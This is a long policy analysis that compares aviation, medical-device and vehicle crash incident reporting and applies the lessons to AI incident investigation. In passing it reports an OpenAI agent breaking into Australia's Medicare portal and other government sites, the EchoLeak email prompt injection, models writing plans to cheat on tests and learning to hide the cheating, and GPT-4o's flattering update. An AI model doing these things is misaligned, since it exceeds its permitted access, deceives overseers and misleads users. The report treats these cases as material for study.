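On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737-800 dived from 29,000 feet into a mountainside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China was the state of occurrence, registry and operator. The United States took part in the investigation because an American company had designed and built the aircraft, and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) sent both flight recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington.

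The position in May 2026, more than four years later, was as follows.

| Record | What the public has |
|---|---|
| Preliminary report | A summary from April 2022 |
| Anniversary statements | 2023 and 2024 only |
| Flight data | An NTSB report dated 1 July 2022, released around 1 May 2026 |
| Cockpit voice recording | No audio and no transcript |
| Final report | Nothing |

The CAAC indicated from the start that it would not publish the full preliminary report, according to The Vibes, a Malaysian news site. This was probably within the rules, since ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a state may mark such a report as confidential. The missing anniversary statements are harder to defend, because Annex 13 requires them.

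The flight data became public through an American freedom of information request, which an anonymous Chinese citizen filed with the NTSB in January 2026, according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, an article on an aviation blog. The NTSB's report shows that both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising, and that nobody moved them back. As the Associated Press explains in *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle* (2026), a pilot has to pull each switch out before it will move, so it is unlikely that they were moved by accident.

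The data don't show who moved the switches or why. One expert who made this point to CNN's Regan also said the sequence is very hard to reconcile with mechanical failure (*Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*). The voice recording might settle the question. NTSB engineers recovered four audio files from the damaged recorder, sent them to the CAAC and kept no copy. The CAAC has previously denied that the crash was intentional.

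In a May 2025 letter, the CAAC refused another citizen's request for information because disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability". It cited Articles 14 and 36(3) of China's disclosure rules, according to Aviation A2Z, a trade site. The CAAC did not explain in the letter how a crash report would threaten security. Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) also gives national security as the reason for withholding the final report.

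Annex 13 offers only a weak remedy when the investigating state publishes neither a final report nor an anniversary statement. A participating state can ask for consent to publish the safety issues itself, and should publish them if it gets no reply within 30 days, but an explicit refusal seems to block this route. American law has a stronger provision that lets the NTSB release its records of a foreign investigation two years after the accident, even if the other country hasn't finished. The public knows about the fuel switches because of a domestic rule of this kind and because there was a copy of the data in Washington. China held the only copy of the voice recording, and nothing from it has been made public.

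### A flight recorder for AI agents

Investigators of an AI failure need records too, and agents have no standard recorder. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation uses for human error. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- System factors are fixed before the agent starts work. They include its training data, the way the developer trained it, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools.
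- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a sound plan incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and makes no claim that the agent thinks as a person does.

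Factors from all three groups usually combine. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant in 2025, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The scaffolding failed to filter the email, and the assistant had access to the inbox. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognised that it came from someone else and followed it anyway. Anyone building a similar assistant would want to know which error occurred, because the two could need different fixes. An investigator could start to tell the two errors apart using the model's logs and written reasoning, which Microsoft did not publish.

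Most of the records in the middle column below are ones that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep.

| Aircraft record | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Time-stamped log of every input, output and use of a tool | The developer holds it and may delete it |
| Cockpit voice recorder | The model's written reasoning | It may not reflect how the model reached its decision |
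| Maintenance log | Record of changes to the model, system prompt and scaffolding | Several changes may arrive together |
| Wreckage | Saved copy of the exact model version, its settings and the state of its tools | Outside websites will have changed |
| Radar and control tower recordings | Server logs of the systems that the agent contacted | The victim may not have kept them |

A model's written reasoning can be revealing. OpenAI's models, for example, have written out plans to cheat on a test before cheating. Because the reasoning reads like an explanation, investigators may be tempted to trust it more than the other records. But Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and that training a model not to write about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An investigator should treat the reasoning as a witness statement and check it against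 the log of actions.

The record of changes also has limits, because a failure may have no single broken part to find. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and could say only that the combination may have been responsible.

AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators because they can repeat the event. With the same model version, settings and tools, they can run the agent hundreds of times, change one condition and count how often the failure recurs. In the Medicare breach, one hypothesis is that training had rewarded the agent for getting round obstacles, as OpenAI found in the Hugging Face case. Another is that nobody told the agent to stop when a site refused it access. Investigators could build a copy of the portal and run the agent with and without such an instruction.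 If the instruction nearly stopped the break-ins, other developers could easily adopt it at once. If the break-ins continued, training would be a more likely cause, and the fix would take longer.

Such tests are possible only if the records survive. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. The Medicare agent was OpenAI's own, so its records still existed in August. If a customer had run it under a 30-day limit, the log would have been deleted by 19 July, more than three weeks before the date by which OpenAI had recorded the breach.

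Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where an agent handles money, has access to a user's accounts or works with dangerous information. Longer storage increases the risk to privacy, since the logs contain whatever people told the agent. Sidhu and colleagues add that removing names only partly protects people, because attackers can sometimes still identify them.

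Flight 5735 also suggests that no single party should control the only copy of the logs. A developer could give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs. That body could not read the logs from the fingerprint, but it could later check whether the developer had altered them. It could not recover deleted logs, so for the most serious incidents it would also need an encrypted copy.

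### What carries over to AI

A few companies train frontier AI models, much as a few manufacturers build aircraft, so an investigator who understood those companies' systems could work on many cases. The similarity to aviation is much weaker for the thousands of businesses that build products on the models.

A bigger difference is that aviation has few accidents. IATA counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025, so governments can fully investigate nearly every one. AI agents fail far more often, mostly in minor ways. An AI investigator would have to choose a few cases a year to investigate fully and rely on short reports for the rest.

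An airliner crash is hard to hide, but several victims of the 2026 agent breaches noticed nothing. A rule that required the victim's country to act first would not have helped in these cases. Under another provision of Annex 13, the state of registry or of the operator must notify the State of Occurrence of a serious incident if that state is unaware of it. An equivalent rule for AI would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, provided that OpenAI had first told the United States.

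It is less clear who should lead an AI investigation. In aviation the wreckage usually lies in the State of Occurrence, whereas the evidence about an AI agent is mostly with its developer. An incident like the Grok images also occurs in dozens of countries at once. The developer's home state could lead, as the state of registry does over international waters, but then the United States and China would run most of the important investigations, each with an interest in protecting its own companies. Annex 13 limits this problem by giving other states the right to take part in the investigation and have their objections printed. Those rights seem more useful for AI than the rule on who leads, and two governments could agree on them without waiting for AI to have a treaty body.

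Confidential reporting could begin sooner, since it needs no agreement between countries. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. NASA's offer would attract few AI engineers, because they have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. The EU's aviation rule is therefore the better model, because it stops employers from punishing staff for what they report. Removing names will also protect people less well in AI, because only ten people may know about a particular training run, whereas a report about a Boeing 737 could come from any of thousands of pilots.

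### Whether no-blame rules shield companies

No-blame rules face the same objection as a safe harbour, that a negligent company could use them to escape accountability. Victims' families would get recommendations when they wanted someone held responsible. The objection is stronger for AI than for aviation, where regulators had detailed safety requirements and the power to ground aircraft long before they promised anyone leniency.

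Aviation's protections are narrower than the phrase "no blame" suggests. NASA's system protects a person who reports an honest mistake but gives the airline no immunity. In a suit for damages, American courts can admit the factual reports of NTSB investigators, but not the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident. The 737 MAX investigations did not stop prosecutors from charging Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal that postponed the prosecution, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request. Many of the victims' families consider that outcome far too lenient, but their complaint is about prosecutors' decisions, which Annex 13 did not require.

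AI rules could make the same division by protecting employees and the investigators' analysis, but not the logs. A safe harbour for developers, like the one GovAI proposes, would go further than NASA's system because it would protect the company itself. If governments want to offer one, aviation's conditions are a sensible minimum. They set a short deadline for reporting and exclude deliberate violations, crimes and events that have already caused serious harm.

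## Writing reports that can be compared: medical device codes and AI templates

An investigator who finds the cause of a failure must describe it so that people in other countries can recognise the same fault in their own records. Honest reports of the same fault can fail to match. Suppose an update to a company's tumour-detection software makes it miss small tumours. A hospital in Spain reports one patient's delayed diagnosis, on a form with no space for a software version. The company's Canadian office reports reduced sensitivity in version 4.1, which had processed 300 scans, and uses the product's Canadian brand name. A search for "delayed diagnosis" would find only the Spanish report, and a reader who found both couldn't tell whether they described the same fault. Incident totals would not be comparable either, because the hospital counted a patient and the company counted a faulty update.

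Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as one of the open problems for AI. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. Medical device regulators have been working on making reports comparable for much longer, and an international group of them published common guidance in 2006.

### Seven groups of codes

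The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains a shared vocabulary for adverse events, the term regulators often use for incidents involving devices. Each term in the vocabulary has a definition and a code, and the codes fall into seven groups. A guide from IMDRF (2026) shows manufacturers and hospitals how to choose codes, and one of its examples is about AI.

In the example, software that flags suspected pneumonia on chest X-rays missed a case in a 73-year-old patient with a chronic lung disease, who then needed intensive care. The manufacturer found that the training data had included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. It would code the report like this:

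1. **Device problem.** The software gave a false negative result (A090803).
2. **Component.** The part involved was computer software (G02008).
3. **Signs and symptoms.** The patient's pneumonia got worse (E0733, pneumonia).
4. **Health impact.** Five codes apply, including misdiagnosis (F13), delay to diagnosis (F04) and delay to treatment (F05).
5. **Type of investigation.** The manufacturer reviewed the event log (B24) and information from the hospital (B15).
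6. **Findings.** There was a problem with the AI's training or validation (C1010).
7. **Conclusion.** The manufacturer traced the cause to the training or validation process (D19).

The codes are hierarchical. A090803 belongs under A0908, which covers incorrect, inadequate or imprecise results. A reporter should choose the most specific term that fits, and an analyst can later combine all the reports under the broader term.

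A first report needs a code from every group even if the manufacturer knows only which device was involved. Where information is missing, the manufacturer uses a special code, such as A26 for an unknown device problem or D16 for a conclusion that is not yet available. Readers can then tell that the reporter didn't know the answer, rather than skipped the question. The manufacturer updates the codes as it learns more, but the device problem codes must always describe what people observed at the time, so that a later theory about the cause doesn't replace the original observation.

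The codes leave out some of the most useful facts in the X-ray case. The fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions. Another manufacturer could find the case by searching for C1010, but would have to read the written account to learn that it should retest existing abilities after adding new ones.

Two careful people may code the same event differently, even with definitions. For a patient whose treatment was cancelled after an implant broke, the guide allows either "cancelled treatment" or "delay to treatment". Its example about a runaway wheelchair has no findings code, although the guide calls for a code from every group.

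The vocabulary also changes. *IMDRF Updates Terminologies for Categorized Adverse Event Reporting* (Boldrick and Pugh, 2025) lists 36 new terms, 56 changed ones and eight retired ones in a single update. The forum updated the terms again in March 2026 (Kemp, 2026, *UPDATED! IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology 2026*). A vocabulary for AI incidents would probably need revising at least as often. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on older technology would now put most AI incidents under "other", but that continual revision makes years harder to compare.

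### Identifying the product

The codes describe the failure but not the product. To identify the product, the United States, the European Union and China have each introduced unique device identifiers, numbers that manufacturers put on the label and enter in an official database. The first part of the number identifies the manufacturer and model, and the second gives production details such as the batch, serial number or expiry date. If reports from two hospitals have the same first part, they concern the same model, whatever each hospital calls it. Matching reports this way is less reliable across borders, because a company can give different numbers to the versions it sells in different markets.

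The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a rule for software that would suit AI. If a change affects the software's performance, safety, intended use or interpretation of data, the manufacturer must assign a new model number. For a minor bug fix or security patch, the manufacturer changes only the production part of the device's code.

General-purpose AI models have no equivalent number. Developers name their own models and can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. GPT-4o, for example, kept its name after an update made it excessively flattering. Under the device rule, that update would arguably have required a new number, and a foreign regulator could have seen at once which complaints came from the flattering version.

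### Sharing reports between regulators

The forum's members include the regulators of the United States, the European Union, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Russia and Brazil. Its documents aren't binding. Casus Consulting says that American, European, British and Australian authorities use the codes, and that European reports of serious incidents must include device problem codes. China's 2018 measures on device adverse events do not prescribe the forum's codes, so a Chinese report may need to be recoded as well as translated before it can be compared with an American one.

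Regulators can send each other individual warnings through the forum's National Competent Authority Report programme. An authority that sees a serious problem summarises it on a standard form and sends the form to the other participants, in confidence if necessary. IMDRF has also drafted a common data set for exchanging adverse event data, with agreed fields, a format and guidance on confidentiality. Each country still decides how to search the data for signs of danger.

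Manufacturers also carry information across borders, because some countries require them to report events that happened in other countries. The periods below generally run from when the manufacturer learns of the event.

| Event | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 10 days if unanticipated, otherwise 15 | 20 days |
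| Malfunction that could have caused death or serious injury | 30 days | 15 days | 20 days |
| Urgent cases | 5 working days, if action is needed to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm | 2 days for a serious threat to public health | 12 hours for a cluster of events |
| Event abroad | 30 days, if the company sells the same or a similar device in the United States | Corrective action abroad must be reported if the reason for it also affects devices sold in the EU | 30 days, if the event caused or could have caused death or serious injury |

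All three jurisdictions require reports of some near misses, which the AI rules mostly leave out. The duty to report foreign events is also unusual in AI law. It works without cooperation between governments because the company already knows about the event and has a legal presence in each market. California's SB 53 comes close, because its loss-of-control trigger is not limited to deaths in the state, but it covers far fewer events.

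### Where device reporting falls short

Good codes can't help with events that nobody reports. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress later required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, so the estimate doesn't describe current reporting. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare.

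Even in a mature system with a legal duty to report and a standard form, the reports that do arrive can be late or incomplete. Everhart and colleagues (2025), writing in the *BMJ*, examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers had sent 71% within the 30-day limit and nearly 14% after it. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were on time.

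Regulators also act differently on similar information. The Implant Files, a 2018 investigation published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and carried out by more than 250 reporters in 36 countries, found that some devices stayed on sale in one country after being withdrawn in another. For example, Allergan's textured breast implants, which doctors had linked to a rare lymphoma, left the European market in December 2018 after their safety certificate expired, but stayed on sale in the United States until July 2019.

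The FDA already knew about the lymphoma and had decided in May 2019 that the evidence didn't justify a ban. A better form would not have settled the disagreement over that decision. But the FDA asked for a recall in July, after newer figures attributed 481 of the 573 known cases worldwide to Allergan implants. It could single out Allergan only because enough reports named the manufacturer. If the reports had listed just "breast implant", the FDA would have counted the same number of patients without knowing which product to withdraw.

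The EU planned a single database, EUDAMED, for device identifiers, certificates and incident reports. It was supposed to open in 2020. Four of its six modules became compulsory on 28 May 2026, covering companies, devices and their identifiers, certificates, and market surveillance. The incident module was not among them, so manufacturers still had to send incident reports through national channels. The EU has therefore found it easier to agree on how to identify devices than to collect reports about them in one place.

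The forms have a different weakness when the device uses AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examines FDA reports from 2010 to 2023, with data covering 823 AI devices and 943 adverse event reports. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. The other devices may have been very safe, but doctors may also have ignored the software when they disagreed with it, or nobody may have connected a late diagnosis with an AI error.

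The FDA's form is designed for a single event in which a device malfunctions or a patient is hurt. Babic and colleagues identify problems with AI that don't fit this pattern:

- The patients may come to differ from those in the training data.
- The relationship between a scan and a disease may change, for example because a new treatment alters how the disease looks.
- The software may give very different results for two patients who are nearly the same.

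A doctor who sees one missed tumour can't tell that the software's accuracy has fallen from 94% to 88%. The IMDRF codes now have terms for a training problem, but someone has to detect the problem before anyone can report it with those terms. A regulator would need regular performance figures as well as incident reports to find a slow decline.

### What the AI templates ask for

The OECD built its common reporting framework from four existing resources, including two collections of AI incidents and a product recall portal. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes how the team reduced 88 possible criteria to 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the resources, and the team added the other 19 to fill gaps.

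Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer, and the system's name and version are optional because anyone may submit a report, including a member of the public who doesn't know which model a company uses. A valid OECD report could therefore omit nearly everything that would help another country match it to a report of its own. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory, and a regulator that receives reports from developers would have good reason to do so.

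The European Commission has two templates. Its *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft for reports under Article 73. Parts of it look like an adapted device form. One field refers to the "manufacturer", although the AI Act uses the term "provider", and others are for a serial number, batch number and firmware version, which an online model usually doesn't have. The second template covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its fields follow the EU Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

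The table compares what a reporter would enter. The last column uses the list of required information in act legal's account.

| | OECD framework | Commission: high-risk systems (draft) | Commission: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence | Start, end, detection, and when the company knew the event was reportable | Start and end, or best approximations |
| System | Name, version, developer or deployer, task and level of autonomy | EU database number, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions | The model involved |
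| Cause | Categories such as direct cause, contributing factor and human error, with optional detail on the data and the model | Free text on the likely cause, with the root cause in the final report | Chain of events first, then a root cause analysis with the model's inputs and outputs |
| People affected | Groups such as children, workers and the general public | Estimated number of users | The victim or affected group |

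Sidhu and colleagues compare the approaches of the OECD, the Commission and CSET. The Commission fields they describe match the high-risk template. They warn that the template's end date has no formal definition and could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If a chatbot leaks an address on Monday, the developer fixes the chatbot on Tuesday and a stalker uses the address until Friday, one reporter could correctly give Tuesday as the end date and another Friday.

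The Commission's focus on users is a problem in the X-ray example because the radiologist uses the software but the patient gets hurt. A reporter who took the wording literally would enter one affected user and mention the patient only in the free text. People hit by a self-driving car or rejected by a lender's software are often not users either. The OECD's categories and the "affected group" in the Commission's other template both include them.

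The OECD's categories for causes make answers easier to count and compare, but they can encourage a reporter to tick "human error" in the first week, before anyone has investigated. The Commission accepts a preliminary explanation and waits for the final report, which makes it easier to answer honestly at that stage. However, Sidhu and colleagues caution that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers.

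CSET's proposal is the most demanding. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out components for a mandatory reporting system, which would also cover near misses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Whoever files a report would supply technical documents about the model and its data, and say how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it. CSET also recommends an independent agency to find facts that aren't apparent when the company files its report. Without one, many of the fields that are harder to fill in would probably stay empty.

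Sidhu and colleagues think these differences reflect a disagreement about what reports are for. A report can be short if regulators only need it to decide where to look, but analysing causes requires far more technical detail. Their template is meant to serve both purposes in stages. A first report must include the model's name and version, the suspected causes and everyone affected, including people who weren't users. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The receiving body assigns a number that links later reports to the first.

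The European Commission (2025) said in its draft guidance on Article 73 that it sought to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The OECD's category of physical harm fits "harm to a person's health" on the EU's high-risk template, and so does psychological harm if it is a health problem. But someone reading a completed EU template can't tell which of the two the reporter meant. Reputational harm has no category of its own on the template.

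Software could do much of this conversion. Sidhu and colleagues cite work by Mylius, who used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, and a model could also assign codes consistently to thousands of written accounts. This makes tick-boxes somewhat less important than they were when IMDRF began its work. But a model can't recover a version number that the reporter never wrote down, so regulators would do better to require a few basic facts than a long list of categories.

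Sidhu and colleagues do not include a Chinese template in their comparison. Medical device regulators from China, the United States and the EU have a forum where they discuss a common vocabulary. The OECD's framework cannot provide one for AI unless China, which is not an OECD member, chooses to use a standard it had no vote on.

### The Medicare portal breach on two forms

The June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal shows how much of a real case fits these forms. Applying them to the breach is only an exercise, because OpenAI probably had no duty to file an EU report. The general-purpose template is the closer match because the agent ran on an experimental OpenAI model. Most of the facts come from Information Age's account of the documents tabled in parliament.

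| Fact | OECD framework | Commission's general-purpose template |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end dates |
| The portal belongs to an Australian agency | Country (optional); affected stakeholder, "government" (optional) | Victim or affected group |
| The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards | Name and version (optional) | Model involved |
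| It made the server carry out instructions, read program files and settings, and created a small test file | Description | Chain of events |
| OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records | Severity and harm type | Resulting harm |
| OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August | No field | No item |
| OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence | Action taken (optional) | Response |

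If the reporter filled in the optional OECD fields, both forms would show what the agent did, whom it affected and how OpenAI responded, mostly in free text. The date is one of the few facts a computer could match directly, but reports from different time zones could give different dates for the same incident. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), Prime Minister Albanese gave 18 June, the date in California. A program that matched only identical dates would treat the reports as two incidents.

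Neither form has a separate field for the date of detection, although the breach went unnoticed for weeks and other developers would want to know why. The Commission's high-risk template has one, but a reporter using it would have no EU database number to enter, and the "number of users affected" would probably be zero.

The recorded severity would depend on who filled in the form. OpenAI could call the event a hazard, since it found no sign of stolen personal data or lasting damage. The Australian government could reasonably call it an incident, because breaking into a public server is itself a harm. The OECD's form allows either answer, so a count of incidents by severity would vary with whose report was used.

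The number of incidents is also uncertain. OpenAI later told Australia about other government sites that its agents had accessed. The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to count as one incident, and the EU Code lets a company group similar incidents in one report. OpenAI could therefore file one report, while each Australian agency that owned a site filed its own.

The cause would be the hardest field to complete. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported in September that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may have got in by following the site's own directions. But OpenAI's email to the agency, which became public later, describes the agent running instructions on the server and writing a file, which suggests it did more than follow directions. Both accounts could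 be true if the agent got in through the open address.

On the OECD's form, OpenAI might then tick "contributing factor" and Australia "direct cause". An engineer elsewhere who read OpenAI's answer might check websites for open addresses, while one who read Australia's might train agents to stop when a site refuses them access. The agent's activity log could show whether the open address or the agent's behaviour mattered more, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released it when Martin wrote.

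## Measuring how often failures happen: what vehicle crash reporting shows

Even reports that match perfectly don't show how common a failure is. If AI agents broke into five public servers last year and ten this year, they may have become more dangerous, or people may have run four times as many of them. To tell which, a regulator needs a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of use during which they happened. For vehicles, exposure is usually measured in distance driven.

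Suppose that two robotaxi companies had the following year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 20 million | 5 million |
| Crashes with more than $1,000 of damage | 40 | 15 |
| Rate per million miles | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Crashes that sent someone to hospital | 12 | 1 |
| Rate per million miles | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the law requires a report whenever damage exceeds $1,000, A reports more than twice as many crashes as B but has the lower rate. If only crashes that send someone to hospital are reportable, B has the lower rate, but just two more such crashes would raise its rate to A's.

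The comparison is more misleading across a border. If A works in a country with the first threshold and B in a country with the second, their official rates are 2.0 and 0.2, and A looks ten times as dangerous. When both companies report under the same threshold, their rates differ by at most a factor of three, and under the first threshold A has the lower rate.

The crash risk over a given distance also varies from city to city. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026), a local television analysis, reports that robotaxis' advantage over human drivers is widest in Phoenix. A company that drives mostly there could have a lower crash rate than a rival with equally good software in a city where driving is riskier.

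### The US crash reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required crash reports from named manufacturers and operators since 2021. Its order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a human to keep watching the road.

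Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving, a crash after which any vehicle needs towing also counts. The company must report within five days of learning of the crash. Companies report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly, generally those with more than $1,000 of damage. A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

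The trigger does not depend on what caused the crash. A company must report even if it thinks the other driver was entirely at fault, and even if it has not verified the facts. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the system handed back control just before impact. Most of the AI triggers, by contrast, allow a developer to decide that its model was not responsible. An AI rule built like NHTSA's might require a report whenever an agent had access to a hospital's systems in the hour before they failed, and leave investigators to determine the cause.

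The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and reduced the burden on companies. Previously, they had one day to report the most severe crashes. The $1,000 threshold is new, a tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable, and when a crash involves several companies, usually only one has to report it. Counts from before and after that date therefore measure somewhat different things.

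Tesla has reported nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes, about 85% of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation by the news site Electrek. That implies around 4,700 crashes across all companies. Lambert thinks Tesla's drivers also cover the most miles with such systems switched on, so the company's share of crashes doesn't show that its system is worse.

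NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where the agency publishes the data, warns against comparing companies for the same reason. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA has not adjusted the crash counts for either. Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. As a result, the company that monitors its cars best can look the most dangerous. The same may be true of the AI developers that searched their records in 2026 and published the breaches they found.

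The public sees only part of each report. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the system was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla withholds all three in nearly every report, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Electrek has had to identify the crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city and time, to local news stories.

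Crash counts can reveal a defect even without data on exposure, such as miles driven. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, a small robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes in Texas. Avride responded that its incidents were falling relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August it recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without giving way. Sixteen similar accounts were enough to find this fault, which a falling incident rate would not have ruled out. Exposure data matters most for later questions, such as whether a fix worked or whether one company does worse than another.

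### What the EU and UN rules collect

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, and UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance. Both work through type approval, in which a national authority approves a model before the manufacturer can sell it. Manufacturers then report to that authority how the system performs on the road.

| | US order | EU rules, fully automated vehicles | UN Regulation 171, driver assistance |
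|---|---|---|---|
| When the system must have been on | Within 30 seconds before the crash | At the time of the collision | Within 5 seconds before the event |
| First report | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | Without delay | As soon as practical |
| Events without a crash | No | Yes, including emergency manoeuvres to avoid one | Some, such as a system fault that switches the assistance off |
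| Exposure | Not collected | Yearly figures per hour or kilometre | Yearly distance driven with the system active and passive |
| Who receives the data | NHTSA, which publishes most of it | Approval and market surveillance authorities and the Commission | The approval authority |

If a driver takes back control 12 seconds before hitting a barrier and breaks an arm, NHTSA would count the crash, but Regulation 171 would not require the manufacturer to notify authorities. The same car could therefore have a lower official crash rate in Europe than in the United States, even if it were equally safe in both.

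The European figures are otherwise more useful for measuring rates. Regulation 171 separates distance driven with the system active from distance driven with it passive, so an authority has the exposure figures it needs to calculate a rate for each. If the software changes significantly during the year, the report must separate the figures by version, and each approved version has an identification number.

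But neither set of rules requires anyone to publish the yearly reports. The United States publishes crash data without mileage, and the EU collects rates that may never be made public. Independent studies of robotaxis depend heavily on mileage that companies such as Waymo choose to publish.

European data on fully automated vehicles will also be sparse for some time. EU rules have limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares the way for lifting that limit only for automated valet parking, at speeds of no more than 30 km/h. With few vehicles in use, there will be few incidents, and people could easily mistake the low count for a good safety record.

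### The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with support from China, the EU and the United States (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The rules require manufacturers to monitor how their systems perform after sale, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and equip vehicles with a device that records driving data.

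The rules have two versions because there are two treaties. Parties to the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's type approvals. The EU belongs to it, but the United States and China do not. The 1998 Agreement also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The EU, the United States and China are all parties to it, according to the Dutch government's treaty list on Overheid.nl.

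Neither version had automatically changed the law in any of the three by early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) circulated the version for the 1958 Agreement, draft Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which doesn't fit that timetable.

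The version for the 1998 Agreement is a global technical regulation, and each government decides whether and how to put it into national law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley, predicts that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations, though it may influence American regulators. China is closer to putting the text into its own regulations. At a UN meeting in January, its representative described a national regulation that was based on the draft but more detailed, according to the meeting record in *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

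The three governments could therefore have similar ideas about what a manufacturer should monitor and still hold the results separately. The 1958 parties share a database, DETA, which they built for approval documents. Regulation 171 already requires an authority to tell all the others when a manufacturer has to correct a driver-assistance system. In 2025 the parties voted 41 to 0 for guidance on using DETA to exchange information about such incidents (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025)), and a proposal from April 2026 would give authorities 14 days to upload information about corrective action on automated lane keeping (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026)). The software changes for this are due in early 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The two countries with the largest robotaxi fleets are outside DETA because they are not parties to the 1958 Agreement.

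### China and the Xiaomi SU7 crash

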